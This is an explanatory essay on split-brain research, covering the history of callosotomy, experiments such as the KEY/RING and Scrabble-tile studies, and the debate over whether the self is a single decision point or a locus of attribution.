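# Split-brain research and the self as a locus of attribution

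## What is a split brain, and what are the two pictures of the self?

A split brain is one in which a surgeon has cut the corpus callosum, the largest bundle of nerve fibres joining the two cerebral hemispheres. Surgeons first performed the operation on people in 1939, as a treatment for severe epilepsy. Most patients recover well and go on talking, working and living much as before. In the laboratory, though, one hemisphere can start an action while the other, which controls speech, describes the action without access to the information behind it. Philosophers and psychologists have argued for more than fifty years over what these cases show about the self. The self might be the place where a person's decisions come about, or it might be whatever people credit the person's actions to, which need not be a place.

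### The wiring, and what the surgeon cuts

Most structures in the brain come in pairs, one on each side. Bundles of fibres called commissures cross the midline and link the matching areas. The largest is the corpus callosum, which has over 200 million fibres according to the neurobiologist Roger Sperry's *Forebrain Commissurotomy and Conscious Awareness* (1977). The anterior, posterior and hippocampal commissures are far smaller.

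Surgeons cut these fibres to try to stop seizures from spreading. A seizure is a sudden excess of electrical activity that usually begins in one hemisphere. In the worst kind, it crosses to the other hemisphere, and the patient may collapse unconscious. If it crosses through the corpus callosum, cutting those fibres might keep one hemisphere out of the seizure, and the patient might stay awake and upright.

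A split-brain patient is a person who has had one of two operations. A callosotomy cuts the corpus callosum but leaves most or all of the smaller commissures in place, while a commissurotomy cuts those as well. Neither operation cuts the brain in two, because the structures beneath the cortex, including the brainstem, remain connected across the midline.

The effects of the surgery depend on the crossed wiring of much of the brain. When a person fixes their gaze on a point, everything to the left of it falls in the left visual half-field, and signals from there go first to the right hemisphere. Signals from the right half-field go first to the left hemisphere. Each eye takes in both half-fields. Fine touch from each hand travels to the opposite hemisphere, which also has the main control of that hand. Control is less strictly crossed further up the arm, which both hemispheres can move. In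 most people, speech depends on the left hemisphere. This arrangement matters little while the corpus callosum is intact, because whatever reaches one hemisphere soon becomes available to the other.

### The 1940s and the 1960s

William van Wagenen, a neurosurgeon in Rochester, New York, performed the first operations. According to The Atlantic's *One Head, Two Brains*, he operated on his first ten patients, aged 10 to 43, between February and May of 1939. The eventual total is uncertain. In *Self-Consciousness and “Split” Brains*, the philosopher Elizabeth Schechter (2018) traces counts that run from ten upwards. The most careful is by the neurosurgeon Joseph Bogen, who went through all the papers and counted thirty-four operations on twenty-eight patients.

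The neurologist Andrew Akelaitis examined these patients at length and found very little wrong with them. Van Wagenen thought this put an end to the old idea that the corpus callosum was the seat of the soul, and by 1949 another scientist was joking that its only demonstrable function was to spread seizures. Akelaitis recorded one oddity, an "apparent conflict between the desired act and the actually performed act", but he had no theory to explain it.

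Schechter offers two reasons why Akelaitis found so little. Van Wagenen probably did not cut the whole corpus callosum in many of his patients, and Akelaitis tested each patient as a neurologist would test anyone, letting them use both hands and see both halves of the view. Recent evidence supports the first reason. *No disconnection syndrome after near-complete callosotomy* (Bekir, Hopf and colleagues, 2025) compares three patients whose corpus callosum was cut completely with one who kept about a centimetre of it at the back. The researchers expected this fourth patient to pass the visual tests and fail the rest. He passed every test of vision, touch, spatial reasoning and language, while the other three showed the usual breakdowns. Sperry had already noted in 1977 that a one-centimetre strand was enough to prevent these breakdowns in animals. One patient is weak evidence for a general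 rule, and the team first tested him almost six years after surgery, by which time his brain could have reorganised around the strand. Still, if Van Wagenen left even a little of the corpus callosum intact, that may have been enough to hide the effect from Akelaitis.

In the 1950s, Sperry and his student Ronald Myers cut both the corpus callosum and the optic chiasm in cats. The optic chiasm is where part of the signal from each eye crosses to the opposite side of the brain. Afterward, an eye patch confined vision to one hemisphere. The animals could then learn to choose circles over crosses with one eye open and crosses over circles with the other, without confusion.

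In 1962 the surgeon Philip Vogel performed a commissurotomy on a man named Bill Jenkins, and Vogel's colleague Bogen wanted to test him. Sperry doubted there was anything to learn, but his graduate student Michael Gazzaniga was keener, and he and Bogen brought in a psychologist, Dr Edwards, to run a standard battery. One test asked Jenkins to copy patterns with coloured blocks. He scored zero using both hands, but when Bogen suggested trying one hand at a time, he copied the patterns quickly with his left. Edwards objected that the test called for both hands. He was measuring the ability of Jenkins as a whole person, while Bogen and Gazzaniga were measuring the ability of his right hemisphere, and nobody without that idea in mind would have thought to test one hand alone. *The legacy of Dr. Roger W. Sperry* (Zaidel and Fabri, 2024) recounts that Sperry later shared the 1981 Nobel Prize for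 his work with patients like Jenkins.

### A small and uneven group

Nearly everything in the classic literature comes from three series of American patients. Vogel performed commissurotomies on the first in the 1960s. Rayport and Wilson performed callosotomies on the second and third, and some of Wilson's patients kept the back of the corpus callosum. Only a few people in each series became regular research participants. *Split-Brain* (de Haan, Corballis and colleagues, 2020), a joint review by researchers who disagree about what the cases mean, found 2,848 publications in one database, and most of the detail in them comes from that small group. Complete operations are now rare. Adults in the United States receive at most a partial one, but surgeons elsewhere still sometimes cut the whole corpus callosum. Three of the patients in the 2025 comparison were recent cases from Germany.

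The patients differ in ways that surgery only partly explains. Many had brain injuries before the operation. Some have developed a little speech controlled by the right hemisphere. Most cannot tell whether a shape on the left matches a shape on the right, but a few can. Schechter singles out N.G., a much-studied patient whose hemispheres have always seemed less independent than those of other patients. General claims about split-brain patients are often based on two or three people, and a result from one may not hold for another.

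Split-brain patients are hard to pick out in daily life, though in the first days or weeks after surgery a patient may be mute or complain of being unable to control the left hand. Bayne (2008) reports in *The Unity of Consciousness and the Split-Brain Syndrome* that patients later drive, hold down jobs and get through ordinary tasks. Bogen spoke of their "social ordinariness". De Haan and colleagues add that nobody has observed patients outside the laboratory systematically or in great detail, so the evidence for this ordinariness comes mostly from what patients, relatives and doctors report.

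### Asking one hemisphere at a time

A split-brain experiment controls where a stimulus goes in and where the answer comes out. The experimenter asks the patient to look at a central point and flashes a word or picture to one side of it for about a tenth of a second, which is too short for the patient to move their eyes and bring the stimulus into the other half-field. The experimenter then asks for an answer in speech, with the right hand, or with the left hand. Speech and the right hand mostly give the left hemisphere's answer, while the left hand mostly gives the right hemisphere's.

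This allows uncrossed trials, in which the stimulus and the answer belong to the same hemisphere, and crossed trials, in which they belong to different hemispheres. Bekir and colleagues count a patient as disconnected on a task when they do better than chance on uncrossed trials and no better than chance on crossed ones. The uncrossed trials are meant to rule out that the patient fails the crossed ones because they are tired or have not understood the task.

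Patients can unintentionally undermine these experiments through cross-cueing, in which one hemisphere informs the other through behaviour that the other can sense. For example, if the word CAT reaches only the right hemisphere and the experimenter asks the patient to say it, the patient's left hand may trace the letters on the back of the right hand, where the left hemisphere can detect them by touch. Much of the skill in designing these experiments lies in preventing this.

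The best-known example uses the words KEY and RING. In the version Schechter describes in a post introducing *Self-Consciousness and “Split” Brains*, the experimenter flashes KEY to the left of the central point and RING to the right at the same moment. The patient's intact left hemisphere controls speech.

The experimenter first asks what he saw, and he says "ring". When asked about the left side, he says that he saw nothing there or that he does not know what it was. The word RING went to the left hemisphere, and speech draws on what that hemisphere has received.

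Next the experimenter shows him pictures of a key, a ring and a keyring, and asks him to point to the one whose name he saw. He points to the ring with his right hand and to the key with his left, because in each case he points to the object named by the word that reached the hemisphere controlling that hand.

Neither hand points to the keyring, which is the most telling result. Someone with an intact corpus callosum would read one compound word. To choose the keyring, the patient would need a process that has both halves of the word at once and can combine them. But KEY stays in his right hemisphere and RING in his left, and no surviving pathway carries enough of either word across to join them. If the experimenter asked whether the two words were the same or different, he would have to guess.

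The word KEY can still indirectly affect what he says. Once he sees his left hand pointing to a key, he can say so. Asked why it is pointing there, he may say he does not know, sincerely give a false reason (which psychologists call confabulation), or work out that KEY must have been the word on the left. Schechter compares this last case to watching another person point at a picture and inferring what that person saw.

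The trial can be described by which signal reached which hemisphere, without assuming that one subject saw KEY and another saw RING. The long dispute over whether these patients have one mind or two depends on that assumption, which Schechter calls highly controversial, though she ends up defending something close to it. The patient's "I saw nothing" may mean "I can't tell you what it was". De Haan and colleagues point out that patients can report that something appeared, and roughly where, anywhere in the view, with either hand and even in words. But the identity of the word clearly does not cross between the hemispheres.

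### Decision point and locus of attribution

People who talk about the self often have one of two pictures in mind, usually without saying which.

In the first picture, the self is a decision point, a single place or process in the brain through which every decision would have to pass. An action is mine because it came from there. In the seventeenth century, Descartes proposed that mind and brain meet at the pineal gland, because he took the mind to be a unity and the gland is one of the few brain structures that don't come in pairs. The gland is no longer thought to play this role, but the picture doesn't depend on it, because the single point could be a process spread across many areas.

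In the second picture, the self is a locus of attribution, the thing to which actions are credited, either by the person acting or by others. The phrase is a label for a family of views, and no school uses it as a name. On these views, an action is mine because I acknowledge it as mine and other people hold me responsible for it, however my brain produced it.

For most people, the two pictures usually agree. A woman decides to leave a party, leaves, and says that she left, and her friends say the same. The pictures differ in the KEY/RING trial. On the usual explanation, the choice of the key arises in the right hemisphere and the answer "ring" arises in the left, and no process that handled both words produced the two responses. A search for the decision point of this trial therefore finds two candidates or none, but people still attribute both responses to one person. *Phenomenal Disunities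 in the Split Brain* (Lövgren, 2025) describes an earlier version of the experiment, from Sperry, in which screens hide the patient's hands and she picks out real objects by touch. Her left hand retrieves a key, but when the experimenter asks her to describe it, she says that she retrieved a ring. The experimenter would say that she retrieved a key, so they disagree about what she did, but neither doubts that she did it.

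Picking an object on request is a slight decision, and the patient had agreed before the flash to do whatever the experimenter asked. A defender of the decision point can say that she made the real decision then, as a whole person, and that the surgery divided only the details of carrying it out. The defender can also suggest that control still comes together in the pathways beneath the cortex, which the surgeon spared. These are serious replies, and they depend on evidence about choices and coordination that a single trial with two words cannot supply. The trial does support the narrower claim that credit for actions can stay in one place when the actions have separate sources, so being the thing that gets the credit is not the same as being the single source.

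The two pictures still differ on what the patient gets wrong when she says "I retrieved a ring." On the first, she may be wrong about both the object and having been the source of the choice, while on the second she is wrong only about the object.

### Three kinds of credit

Attribution itself needs dividing up, since "the patient takes the action as her own" can mean at least three things.

One source of evidence about the self is what people say they did. Sperry once flashed a dollar sign in a patient's left visual field and a question mark in the right, then had him close his eyes and use his left hand to draw what he had seen. He drew the dollar sign, but when asked what he had drawn, he immediately said it was the question mark. A patient who then opens his eyes will correct himself, and may add that he doesn't know why he drew a dollar sign, or that he drew it by mistake. He misreports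 what he drew, then gives the wrong reason for it or none, but he still says "I". Such statements are easy to collect, but in most patients they come only from the speaking hemisphere.

People also have a sense of which actions are their own. Some patients report lasting trouble with the left hand: it unbuttons a shirt they are trying to button, or takes things off a supermarket shelf that they don't intend to buy. They know the hand is theirs, but its actions don't feel like their own. A patient may also claim an act in words without feeling that they chose to do it. Sperry reports that while the right hemisphere was carrying out a task, patients would often make remarks such as "Now, why did I do that?" By saying "I", the patient claims the act. The surprise in the remark suggests that the patient had no sense of setting out to do it, though a passing remark is weak evidence about a feeling.

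Schechter describes an unstated rule that almost everyone follows when attributing decisions and actions to other people, which is that each person has exactly one mind. If a friend announces a decision and then acts against it, we conclude that she changed her mind or that we misunderstood her, not that she has a second mind. If a split-brain patient's left hand drops a tin into the trolley, a companion will attribute the act to the patient, and the shop will expect the patient to pay, however the movement felt to them. De Haan and colleagues note that the everyday experience of patients and those close to them suggests one person after the operation, as it did before.

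## Do the two hemispheres make separate decisions?

Even if everything a split-brain patient does is attributed to one person, those actions could have more than one source. The KEY/RING trial seems to show two, but it is a poor test of decisions because the patient only had to match a picture to a word, and anyone who had read the word would have pointed to the same picture. To find out whether each hemisphere can make decisions, experimenters have to ask questions whose answers are not in the stimulus.

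### What would count as two sources

Separate processing goes on in every brain, so finding it in a split-brain patient is not enough to show that the patient is two people. When people with an intact corpus callosum follow several moving objects on a screen, each hemisphere processes the objects in the opposite half of the view independently of the other. These people still see one scene with all the objects in it, and nobody concludes that each of them is two people.

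In the 1970s, the British brain researcher Donald MacKay set a more demanding standard for calling a split brain a split mind: someone had to show that the two halves value things, choose aims and rank those aims separately. A patient who follows one written instruction with the left hand and another with the right has two streams of processing but may have only one set of aims, because they agreed to do both. LeDoux, Wilson and Gazzaniga (1977) tried to meet MacKay's standard in *A Divided Mind*.

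Two choices are statistically independent if knowing one doesn't help predict the other. A patient's hemispheres share memories from before the operation, so they could often agree even if each were choosing for itself. Disagreement is better evidence of separate decisions, but people with intact brains also contradict themselves from one day to the next. A disagreement between hemispheres is therefore weak evidence until the experimenter knows how often each hemisphere contradicts itself.

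### The ratings and the Scrabble tiles

LeDoux and his colleagues studied P.S., a right-handed boy of fifteen who had suffered severe convulsions at the age of two, with a seizure focus on the left side of his brain. Wilson cut the boy's corpus callosum completely in January 1976. Afterwards his right hemisphere could not produce speech, but it could process a good deal of written and spoken language. P.S. could also answer questions put to this hemisphere by arranging letters, which no earlier split-brain patient had done.

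Researchers often write that a hemisphere "rated" a word or "spelled" an answer. In *A Split-Brain Perspective on Illusionism*, Marinsek and Gazzaniga (2016) explain that this is shorthand for the whole patient minus the other hemisphere. So a right-hemisphere rating is the rating the patient P.S. gave to a word that only his right hemisphere had received.

In the first test, the experimenters flashed a word to one side of the central point, and P.S. pointed to a number from 1 ("good") to 7 ("bad") to show how he felt about it. Some were ordinary words that people readily rate as good or bad, and others came from his own life, such as his name, Paul, and his girlfriend's name, Liz. The right-hemisphere ratings were consistently closer to "bad" than the left-hemisphere ones. Marinsek and Gazzaniga count a gap of four points or more on six of twelve words, though the original paper gives the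 total as sixteen. "Nice", "mother", "sex" and "Paul" all received a 1 through the left hemisphere and a 6 or 7 through the right.

About a month later the experimenters tested P.S. again with sixteen personal words. This time they asked aloud "How much do you like blank?", flashed the missing word, and had him point to one of five options running from "like very much" to "dislike very much". The two hemispheres gave the same rating to twelve of the words. Their ratings differed by more than one step only for "dope", which the right hemisphere rated three steps more favourably.

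LeDoux and colleagues take the first test to show that each hemisphere can have its own way of valuing things, and the second to show that the two can largely agree, as their shared experience would lead one to expect. They also noticed that P.S. was calm on the day of agreement and aggressive and hard to manage on the day of disagreement, and they suggest that the mismatch made him anxious. With only two sessions, it could just as easily be that his bad state made his ratings erratic.

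There are other reasons for caution about the first test. The experimenters changed the scale and most of the words between sessions, so the improvement in agreement may be partly due to a clearer scale. A rating of "bad" for the word "nice" looks more like a misunderstanding than an unusual opinion. P.S. can't simply have read the numbers backwards, because "car" and "money" got a 1 through both hemispheres. But the paper reports no check on whether either hemisphere would give the same word the same rating twice, so it is hard to tell how much of the gap is disagreement and how much is noise.

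The third test let P.S. produce his own answers. An experimenter read aloud a question with a gap in it, such as "Who blank?", and flashed the missing words ("are you") to the right hemisphere. P.S. then spelled his answer from two complete alphabets of Scrabble tiles, mostly with his left hand. On each of these trials he could not say what the missing words were, so his speaking hemisphere had not received the full question.

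He spelled PAUL for who he was, LIZ for his favourite girl and CAR for his favourite hobby. For his favourite person he produced HENRY WI FOZI, evidently meaning Henry Winkler, the actor who played Fonzie on television. Asked what tomorrow was, he correctly spelled SUNDAY. His mood was GOOD, and when the experimenters later put the same question to the left hemisphere he spelled SILLY. (Marinsek and Gazzaniga credit both answers to the right hemisphere, but the original paper does not.)

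When asked what job he would pick, with the word "job" going only to his right hemisphere, P.S. spelled AUTOMOBILE RACE, the answer that writers quote most often. In speech he regularly said he would be a draftsman, and he said so again shortly after the session: "Oh, be a draftsman, I guess."

The different answers may not mean that there were two people with two ambitions. The experimenters asked him once what he would pick if he could choose, and once what he would like to do for a living. Plenty of fifteen-year-olds with intact brains would say racing to the first question and something more practical to the second. His interest in cars was not confined to the right hemisphere either, since he talked about them so much that the experimenters put "car" on their first list. "Drafting" was one of the words in the second rating test, where the right-hemisphere rating was one step more favourable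 than the left, so even if the right hemisphere wanted a different career, it did not dislike drafting.

Simple association might also explain some of the answers. Marinsek and Gazzaniga raise this worry about a similar study of another patient, L.B., who gave pictures a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. When his right hemisphere saw the pictures, he gave a thumbs-down to Hitler and Castro and a thumbs-up to Churchill and scenes from ballet. These verdicts matched what he said about the same pictures when his left hemisphere saw them. But a picture of Hitler could prompt a thumbs-down through long habit, without L.B. consulting his feelings. Marinsek and Gazzaniga reply that P.S. could have spelled anything with his tiles, so his answers must go beyond conditioned responses. This reply works better for GOOD, as a report of his mood that day, than for PAUL, which association would produce after "Who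 are you?"

In the spelling test, P.S. gave sensible, personal answers to questions that his speaking hemisphere had not received. That goes well beyond matching a picture to a word. The result comes closer to MacKay's standard than any earlier one, but it does not show two sets of goals in conflict.

### Two problems at once

If the hemispheres work separately, a split-brain patient should be better than other people at doing two things at once. Jeffrey Holtzman, a psychologist at Cornell, and Gazzaniga tested this in an experiment published in 1985. Gazzaniga (1987) describes the experiment in *Perceptual and Attentional Processes Following Callosal Section in Humans*.

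The screen showed two grids of nine cells, one in each visual half-field. An X appeared in four cells of each grid, one after another, so that each hemisphere received a short sequence of positions. The two sequences were identical on half the trials and different on the other half. After a pause and a tone, another sequence appeared in one grid only, and the observer had to say whether it matched the earlier sequence in that grid.

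Holtzman and Gazzaniga compared one split-brain patient, J.W., to two people with intact brains. The controls did well when the sequences shown to the two hemispheres were identical. They fell to chance when the sequences differed, because they saw a single pattern of eight positions and could not remember it all. J.W. did equally well on both kinds of trial, because each of his hemispheres received an easy problem and had no access to the other's.

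Visual search, the task of finding one item among many, usually takes longer the more items there are. Luck, Hillyard and Mangun (1989), in *Independent hemispheric attentional systems mediate visual search in split-brain patients*, found that patients searched displays covering both half-fields faster than controls did. In 1994, working with Gazzaniga, they compared displays confined to one half-field with displays spread across both. According to the summary by Volz, Hillyard and colleagues in *Unifying control over the body*, patients found the target roughly twice as fast when the items were divided equally between the hemispheres, while people with intact brains were no faster. This is the expected result if the hemispheres search in parallel.

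Yair Pinto and his colleagues, who hold that a split-brain patient remains one conscious agent, have objected that people with intact brains sometimes do better with divided displays too. Volz and colleagues answer that the controls in these two experiments showed no such benefit, and they conclude that the right hemisphere has its own stream of consciousness. *Visual integration across fixation*, a later study of a split-brain patient, reaches the opposite conclusion from similar evidence. It reports that the patient failed to combine information from the two half-fields automatically but could still do so deliberately, and it argues that only unconscious processing had divided.

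Whether the hemispheres make separate decisions can be considered without settling the dispute over consciousness. The memory and search tasks show that the hemispheres can carry out two pieces of work at once, which is more than an intact brain managed on the same tasks. But both tasks have a correct answer, and the experimenter chose the goal, so a patient could do this with a single source of aims.

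The separation is not complete either. Holtzman and Gazzaniga also showed each hemisphere a series of shapes to remember, and found that one hemisphere performed worse when the other saw three different shapes rather than the same shape three times. In a further experiment, J.W. and another patient, V.P., learned ten words with one hemisphere while the other learned two, ten or twenty. They recognised fewer of the ten when the other list was longer, although the effect was not statistically significant for V.P. alone. Gazzaniga concluded that the hemispheres draw on one limited pool of mental resources.

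He also reported that J.W. could not prepare for two places at once. J.W. had to judge whether a digit was odd or even, and arrows showed beforehand where it might appear. He was faster when both arrows pointed to the correct side. When they pointed in opposite directions, he did little better than with no useful cue, even though each hemisphere could in principle have watched its own side. This is hard to reconcile with the search results, and preparing for a place and scanning a display may depend on different mechanisms.

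When people have to respond to two signals in quick succession, the second response comes late, as though both had to pass through one decision stage. Split-brain patients usually show this delay even when each hemisphere has only one signal to handle. The delay should disappear if the hemispheres decided separately, so its cause seems to survive the surgery.

### Two ways of guessing

One experiment does give the patient a choice. George Wolford, a psychologist at Dartmouth, had people guess whether a light would appear at the top or the bottom of a screen. It appeared at the top 80 per cent of the time, in random order. Scientific American's *The Split Brain Revisited* (1998) reports that people try to work out the pattern and guess right only 68 per cent of the time. Guessing "top" on 80 per cent of trials gives this result, because correct "top" guesses make up 0.8 × 0.8 of all trials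 and correct "bottom" guesses 0.2 × 0.2, for a total of 0.68. Guessing "top" every time would make them right 80 per cent of the time, and rats learn to do this.

In split-brain patients, the right hemisphere used the rats' strategy and the left used the usual human one, so the same history of lights led to different ways of guessing depending on which hemisphere was responding. This is better evidence of separate choosing than the search results are, because nothing on the screen determined the next guess. But the hemispheres differed only in method, since both were trying to guess correctly because the experimenter had asked the patient to.

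### Who can take these tests

All of this depends on a right hemisphere that can understand instructions, and most cannot. In his Scientific American article, Gazzaniga says the first three patients of the 1960s turned out to be unusual because their right hemispheres could match words to pictures, spell and rhyme. On his later account, most people's right hemispheres cannot handle even the most rudimentary language. In his 1987 review, he says the vast majority of patients in every surgical series show little cognitive capacity in the right hemisphere, so researchers interested in two active hemispheres work with the few patients who respond.

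A right hemisphere that has language can still lack other cognitive abilities. Gazzaniga and Smylie (1984), in *Dissociation of language and cognition*, gave simple cognitive tasks to two patients with different amounts of right-hemisphere language, and both did poorly on most of the tasks when using that hemisphere. The right hemisphere's abilities can also change over time. J.W. began to speak from his right hemisphere thirteen years after his operation, so two experiments on him a decade apart may have tested a hemisphere with different abilities.

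P.S. is the extreme case. His left-hemisphere seizures, which began when he was two, may have shifted some of his language to the right hemisphere while his brain was still developing. LeDoux and his colleagues acknowledged this and said that his case showed "what can exist", not what is normal. In another patient, a silent right hemisphere might be making no decisions, or making decisions that no one has found a way to detect. So for most split-brain patients, there is little evidence either way.

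### The test with a free choice

A 2020 review by de Haan and colleagues proposes testing this directly by repeatedly asking a split-brain patient to make a free choice and checking whether the two hemispheres make the same choice each time. The reasoning is that two people who each pick a number at random will rarely keep picking the same one.

Having patients answer by pointing or pressing buttons would probably not work, because each hemisphere has some control over both arms. The review suggests having them answer by imagining something instead. Doctors have already used this method with patients in a vegetative state, asking them to imagine playing tennis or walking through their home and looking for the matching activity in a brain scan. In the split-brain version, patients would choose among four options, each tied to its own imagery task. A scanner would record both hemispheres at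 once, and the researchers would use each hemisphere's activity separately to work out which option the patient had chosen.

If the two hemispheres' choices were unrelated, that would be hard to reconcile with a single decision point. Two independent sources with no preferences among the four options would match on a quarter of trials, but people have preferences, and the hemispheres may share them. If the left hemisphere chooses the four options with probabilities p₁ to p₄, and the right with probabilities q₁ to q₄, independent choices will match with probability p₁q₁ + p₂q₂ + p₃q₃ + p₄q₄. If both choose tennis 70 per cent of the time and divide the rest evenly among the other three options, they will match on 52 per cent of trials (0.49 + 0.03) without any link between them.

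Faulty decoding could also make the hemispheres' choices look unrelated. If the signal from one hemisphere were mostly noise, even an intact brain would appear to make two separate choices. The researchers would need to tell the patient what to imagine on some trials and check that they could decode it from each hemisphere alone. They would also need to test volunteers with intact brains, whose two hemispheres should agree.

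If the hemispheres' choices matched far more often than independence predicts, that would be weaker evidence for a single source of decisions than independent choices would be for two. A single source would explain the matches, but so would two sources that influenced each other through the surviving pathways beneath the cortex, or through cross-cueing by small movements of the face or eyes. Both hemispheres might also have the same habit, such as working through the options in order.

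Nobody appears to have run the test on a split-brain patient yet, but a method is being prepared. *Splitting Mental Imagery* (Bekir, Santander and colleagues, 2026), a poster at the Cognitive Neuroscience Society's March 2026 meeting, adapts the imagery scans to displays limited to one visual half-field at a time, for "future Split-Brain Application" (quoted from its title). The three patients with complete cuts in Bekir and colleagues' 2025 comparison might take part, but only if their right hemispheres can process an instruction to choose.

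## How do separated hemispheres still act together?

The memory and search experiments show that a patient's hemispheres can work separately, but this seldom shows in how patients act. Either something inside the brain still connects the hemispheres after the operation, or they coordinate through the body and surroundings they share. Researchers have argued about this since 2017, when a team based in Amsterdam reported that two patients could do things that, according to textbooks, split-brain patients could not do.

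### Answering with either hand

In *Split brain: divided perception but undivided consciousness*, Pinto, Neville and colleagues (2017) tested the textbook rule that split-brain patients can respond to only one side of the visual field with each hand, and to only one side with the voice. Scans confirmed that the corpus callosum was completely cut in both of their patients, DDC and DDV.

The researchers showed dots, simple shapes, tilted rectangles and pictures of objects on one side of a screen, while an eye-tracker checked that the patient was looking at the middle. In some tasks, patients reported whether anything had appeared, or where. In others, they reported which way a rectangle was tilted, named the image, or chose the picture it matched. They answered with the left hand, the right hand or the voice, choosing from set options, and rated their confidence.

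Both patients could tell that something had appeared anywhere in the view, and they recognised its location, tilt and identity well above chance whether they answered with the left hand, the right hand or the voice. If each hemisphere could answer only for its own half of the view, the left hand would have done well with stimuli on the left and badly with stimuli on the right, and the right hand and the voice would have done the opposite. The team never found this reversal. The type of response made no difference even on trials where the patients felt sure, and the team took feeling sure as a sign that they had seen the stimulus consciously.

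De Haan and colleagues describe a patient who was much better at matching a picture to a sample when it appeared on the left side of the screen, and much better at matching a picture to its name when it appeared on the right. Both patterns held whether the patient answered with either hand or by speaking. Levy, Trevarthen and Sperry had found something similar in 1972 with composite faces, which joined half of one person's face to half of another's. Patients who had to name the face mostly went by the half on the right, and patients who had to find a matching picture mostly went by the half on the left, whichever hand they pointed with.

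Like most split-brain patients, though, DDC and DDV could not tell whether a stimulus on one side matched a stimulus on the other.

Pinto, de Haan and Lamme explain this combination in *The Split-Brain phenomenon revisited* (2017) by proposing that a split-brain patient is one conscious agent who experiences two parallel streams of information but cannot combine them. De Haan and colleagues compare this to watching a film whose sound and picture are out of sync, so that one viewer perceives both but cannot fit them together. They add that two agents who had learned to synchronise their behaviour might give the same answers, so the results alone do not establish how many minds the patient has.

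### Cues, and a man who counted

Lukas Volz and Gazzaniga accepted that the patients could give these answers but denied that this required a single controller. In their 2018 letter, Volz and colleagues offered cross-cueing, control of the arm on the same side, and pathways below the cortex as other explanations, which could all be true at once.

Cross-cueing can be as crude as the left hand tracing the letters of CAT on the back of the right. Volz and colleagues think that patients who had surgery many years ago have learned much subtler cues, such as tiny movements of the eyes or face that an observer might not see. A slight pull of the eyes to the left would show that something had appeared there, but not whether it was a cup or a key. If the hemispheres rely on cross-cueing, then, an object's location should pass between them more easily than its identity.

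Volz and colleagues say that this is what Pinto's team found, while Pinto's team reports that the patients also recognised identity well above chance. Both descriptions may be fair, since a patient choosing from a few options can beat chance and still do badly. In their 2020 review, members of both camps agreed that information about location gets across, but said only that there was "some evidence" that anything more does.

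One hemisphere can cue the other about more than a location if the patient has time. In 1971 Gazzaniga and Steven Hillyard flashed one of two numbers to the left half-field of two patients, L.B. and C.C. Both could say which number it was, but they took 200 to 300 milliseconds longer than when the number appeared on the right. The experimenters then flashed single digits from 2 to 9 to L.B., and he named them accurately. His delay grew steadily with the size of the digit, and he said he counted silently until one number "stood out".

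Suppose the digit is 7. It reaches only his right hemisphere, so his left hemisphere, which controls speech, can't name it yet. He starts counting under his breath. When he reaches 7, his right hemisphere produces some small change that his left hemisphere can detect, and he stops and says "seven". If each silent number takes time b, and seeing and speaking take time a, then naming the digit n takes about a + bn, so response time rises in a straight line with n, as the experimenters found. If the digit had simply crossed from one hemisphere to the other, there would be no obvious reason for a 9 to take so much longer than a 2.

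Nobody established what the small change was. It could have been a faint muscle movement or a signal through the pathways below the cortex. The trick also requires information to pass between the hemispheres in both directions, because his right hemisphere could not mark the correct moment unless the count was somehow reaching it.

In *Visual integration across fixation* (2023), Pinto and his colleagues object that a cue can probably carry no more than one bit, which is enough to choose between two options, and that most of their tasks needed more. Picking one of eight digits takes three bits, since 2 × 2 × 2 = 8, but L.B. managed it by going through the numbers and asking whether each was the right one. A patient can therefore work out more from several cues than from one, although this is slow.

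Donald and Valerie MacKay had the patient J.W., often known as Joe, do something like this openly, in what De Haan and colleagues describe as a version of "20 questions". The experimenters flashed a digit on the left and J.W. guessed aloud. His left hand pointed up if the correct number was higher and down if it was lower, until he reached the answer. Someone who always guessed the middle of the remaining range would need at most four guesses for a digit from 1 to 9, so the pointing is a more efficient cue than L.B.'s counting.

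The game looks like a conversation between two agents, one controlling the voice and the other the left hand. But de Haan and colleagues point out that J.W. may instead know the digit, have trouble saying it, and use the game to find the word. People with a name on the tip of their tongue do something similar when they reject one wrong name after another. If so, he should be able to pick out the digit with his right hand, but a correct choice might show only that his right hemisphere can move his right arm.

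### Drawing with the hand on the same side

Volz and colleagues think that each hemisphere's partial control over the arm on its own side may have been enough for DDC and DDV to point. If a dot appears on the left, the right hemisphere receives the visual input and may be able to steer the right arm towards the dot without any information crossing between the hemispheres.

This kind of control has misled researchers before. When one of J.W.'s hemispheres received the word "bow" and the other received "arrow", his left hand drew a bow and an arrow together. Alan Kingstone and Gazzaniga (1995) recognized that the drawing didn't show that his brain had combined the two words, as it had seemed to. A bow next to an arrow looks the same whether one process planned both items or two processes each added one.

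To tell whether the two hemispheres had combined their words, researchers needed a pair of words that mean something different together. When the words were "hot" and "dog", J.W.'s left hand first drew a fire for "hot", which his right hemisphere had received, and then drew a dog on top of it for "dog", which his left hemisphere had received. He never drew a hot dog. J.W. combined the two words only on the paper, just as KEY and RING never became a keyring.

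Someone shown only the finished bow and arrow would assume J.W. drew it from a single idea. They would be wrong about how the drawing came about but right that J.W. drew it. Drawing on paper also let the hemispheres share some of the information that the corpus callosum carries in other people, since both hemispheres could see the fire once it was on the page.

A hemisphere's control of the arm on its own side cannot explain the patients' accurate spoken answers to stimuli on the left, as Volz and colleagues acknowledge. It may not explain accurate pointing either, because Pinto and colleagues say there is very little evidence that this control extends to the fine movements pointing requires. De Haan and colleagues leave the question open. Both hemispheres become active when a healthy person moves one arm, and damage to one hemisphere can affect the arm on the same side, but neither fact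 proves that a hemisphere can direct the hand on its own side without help from the other.

The German patients tested by Bekir and colleagues provide a little evidence about how well a hemisphere controls the hand on its own side. The experimenters asked patients to close their eyes and make gestures such as a thumbs up or a fist. One woman with a complete cut, TJ, did this correctly three times out of three with her right hand, but only four times out of twelve with her left. When she could see the experimenter make the gestures, she copied them with her left hand nine times out of nine. The researchers take this to mean that her right hemisphere understands little speech. But her left hemisphere does understand speech, so if it had good control of her left fingers, she should have made the gestures correctly. At least for her, same-side control does not seem to reach the fingers. It could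 still be good enough for a sweep of the arm, or for a rough drawing done from the shoulder and elbow.

### Pathways below the cortex

The surgery spares some structures below the cortex that handle vision. One is the superior colliculus in the midbrain, which combines visual information from both hemispheres and sends information back to both. In 1968, Colwyn Trevarthen concluded from work with split-brain monkeys that midbrain pathways like this might carry the location of objects across the midline.

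Several results fit this idea. De Haan and colleagues report that patients are highly accurate at judging whether two tilted line segments, shown on opposite sides of their view with a gap between them, would join up or run parallel if extended. Patients can also tell when two dots flashed one after the other on opposite sides create an impression of movement. Neither judgement requires recognising an object, and a facial twitch seems a poor way to convey a line's exact position.

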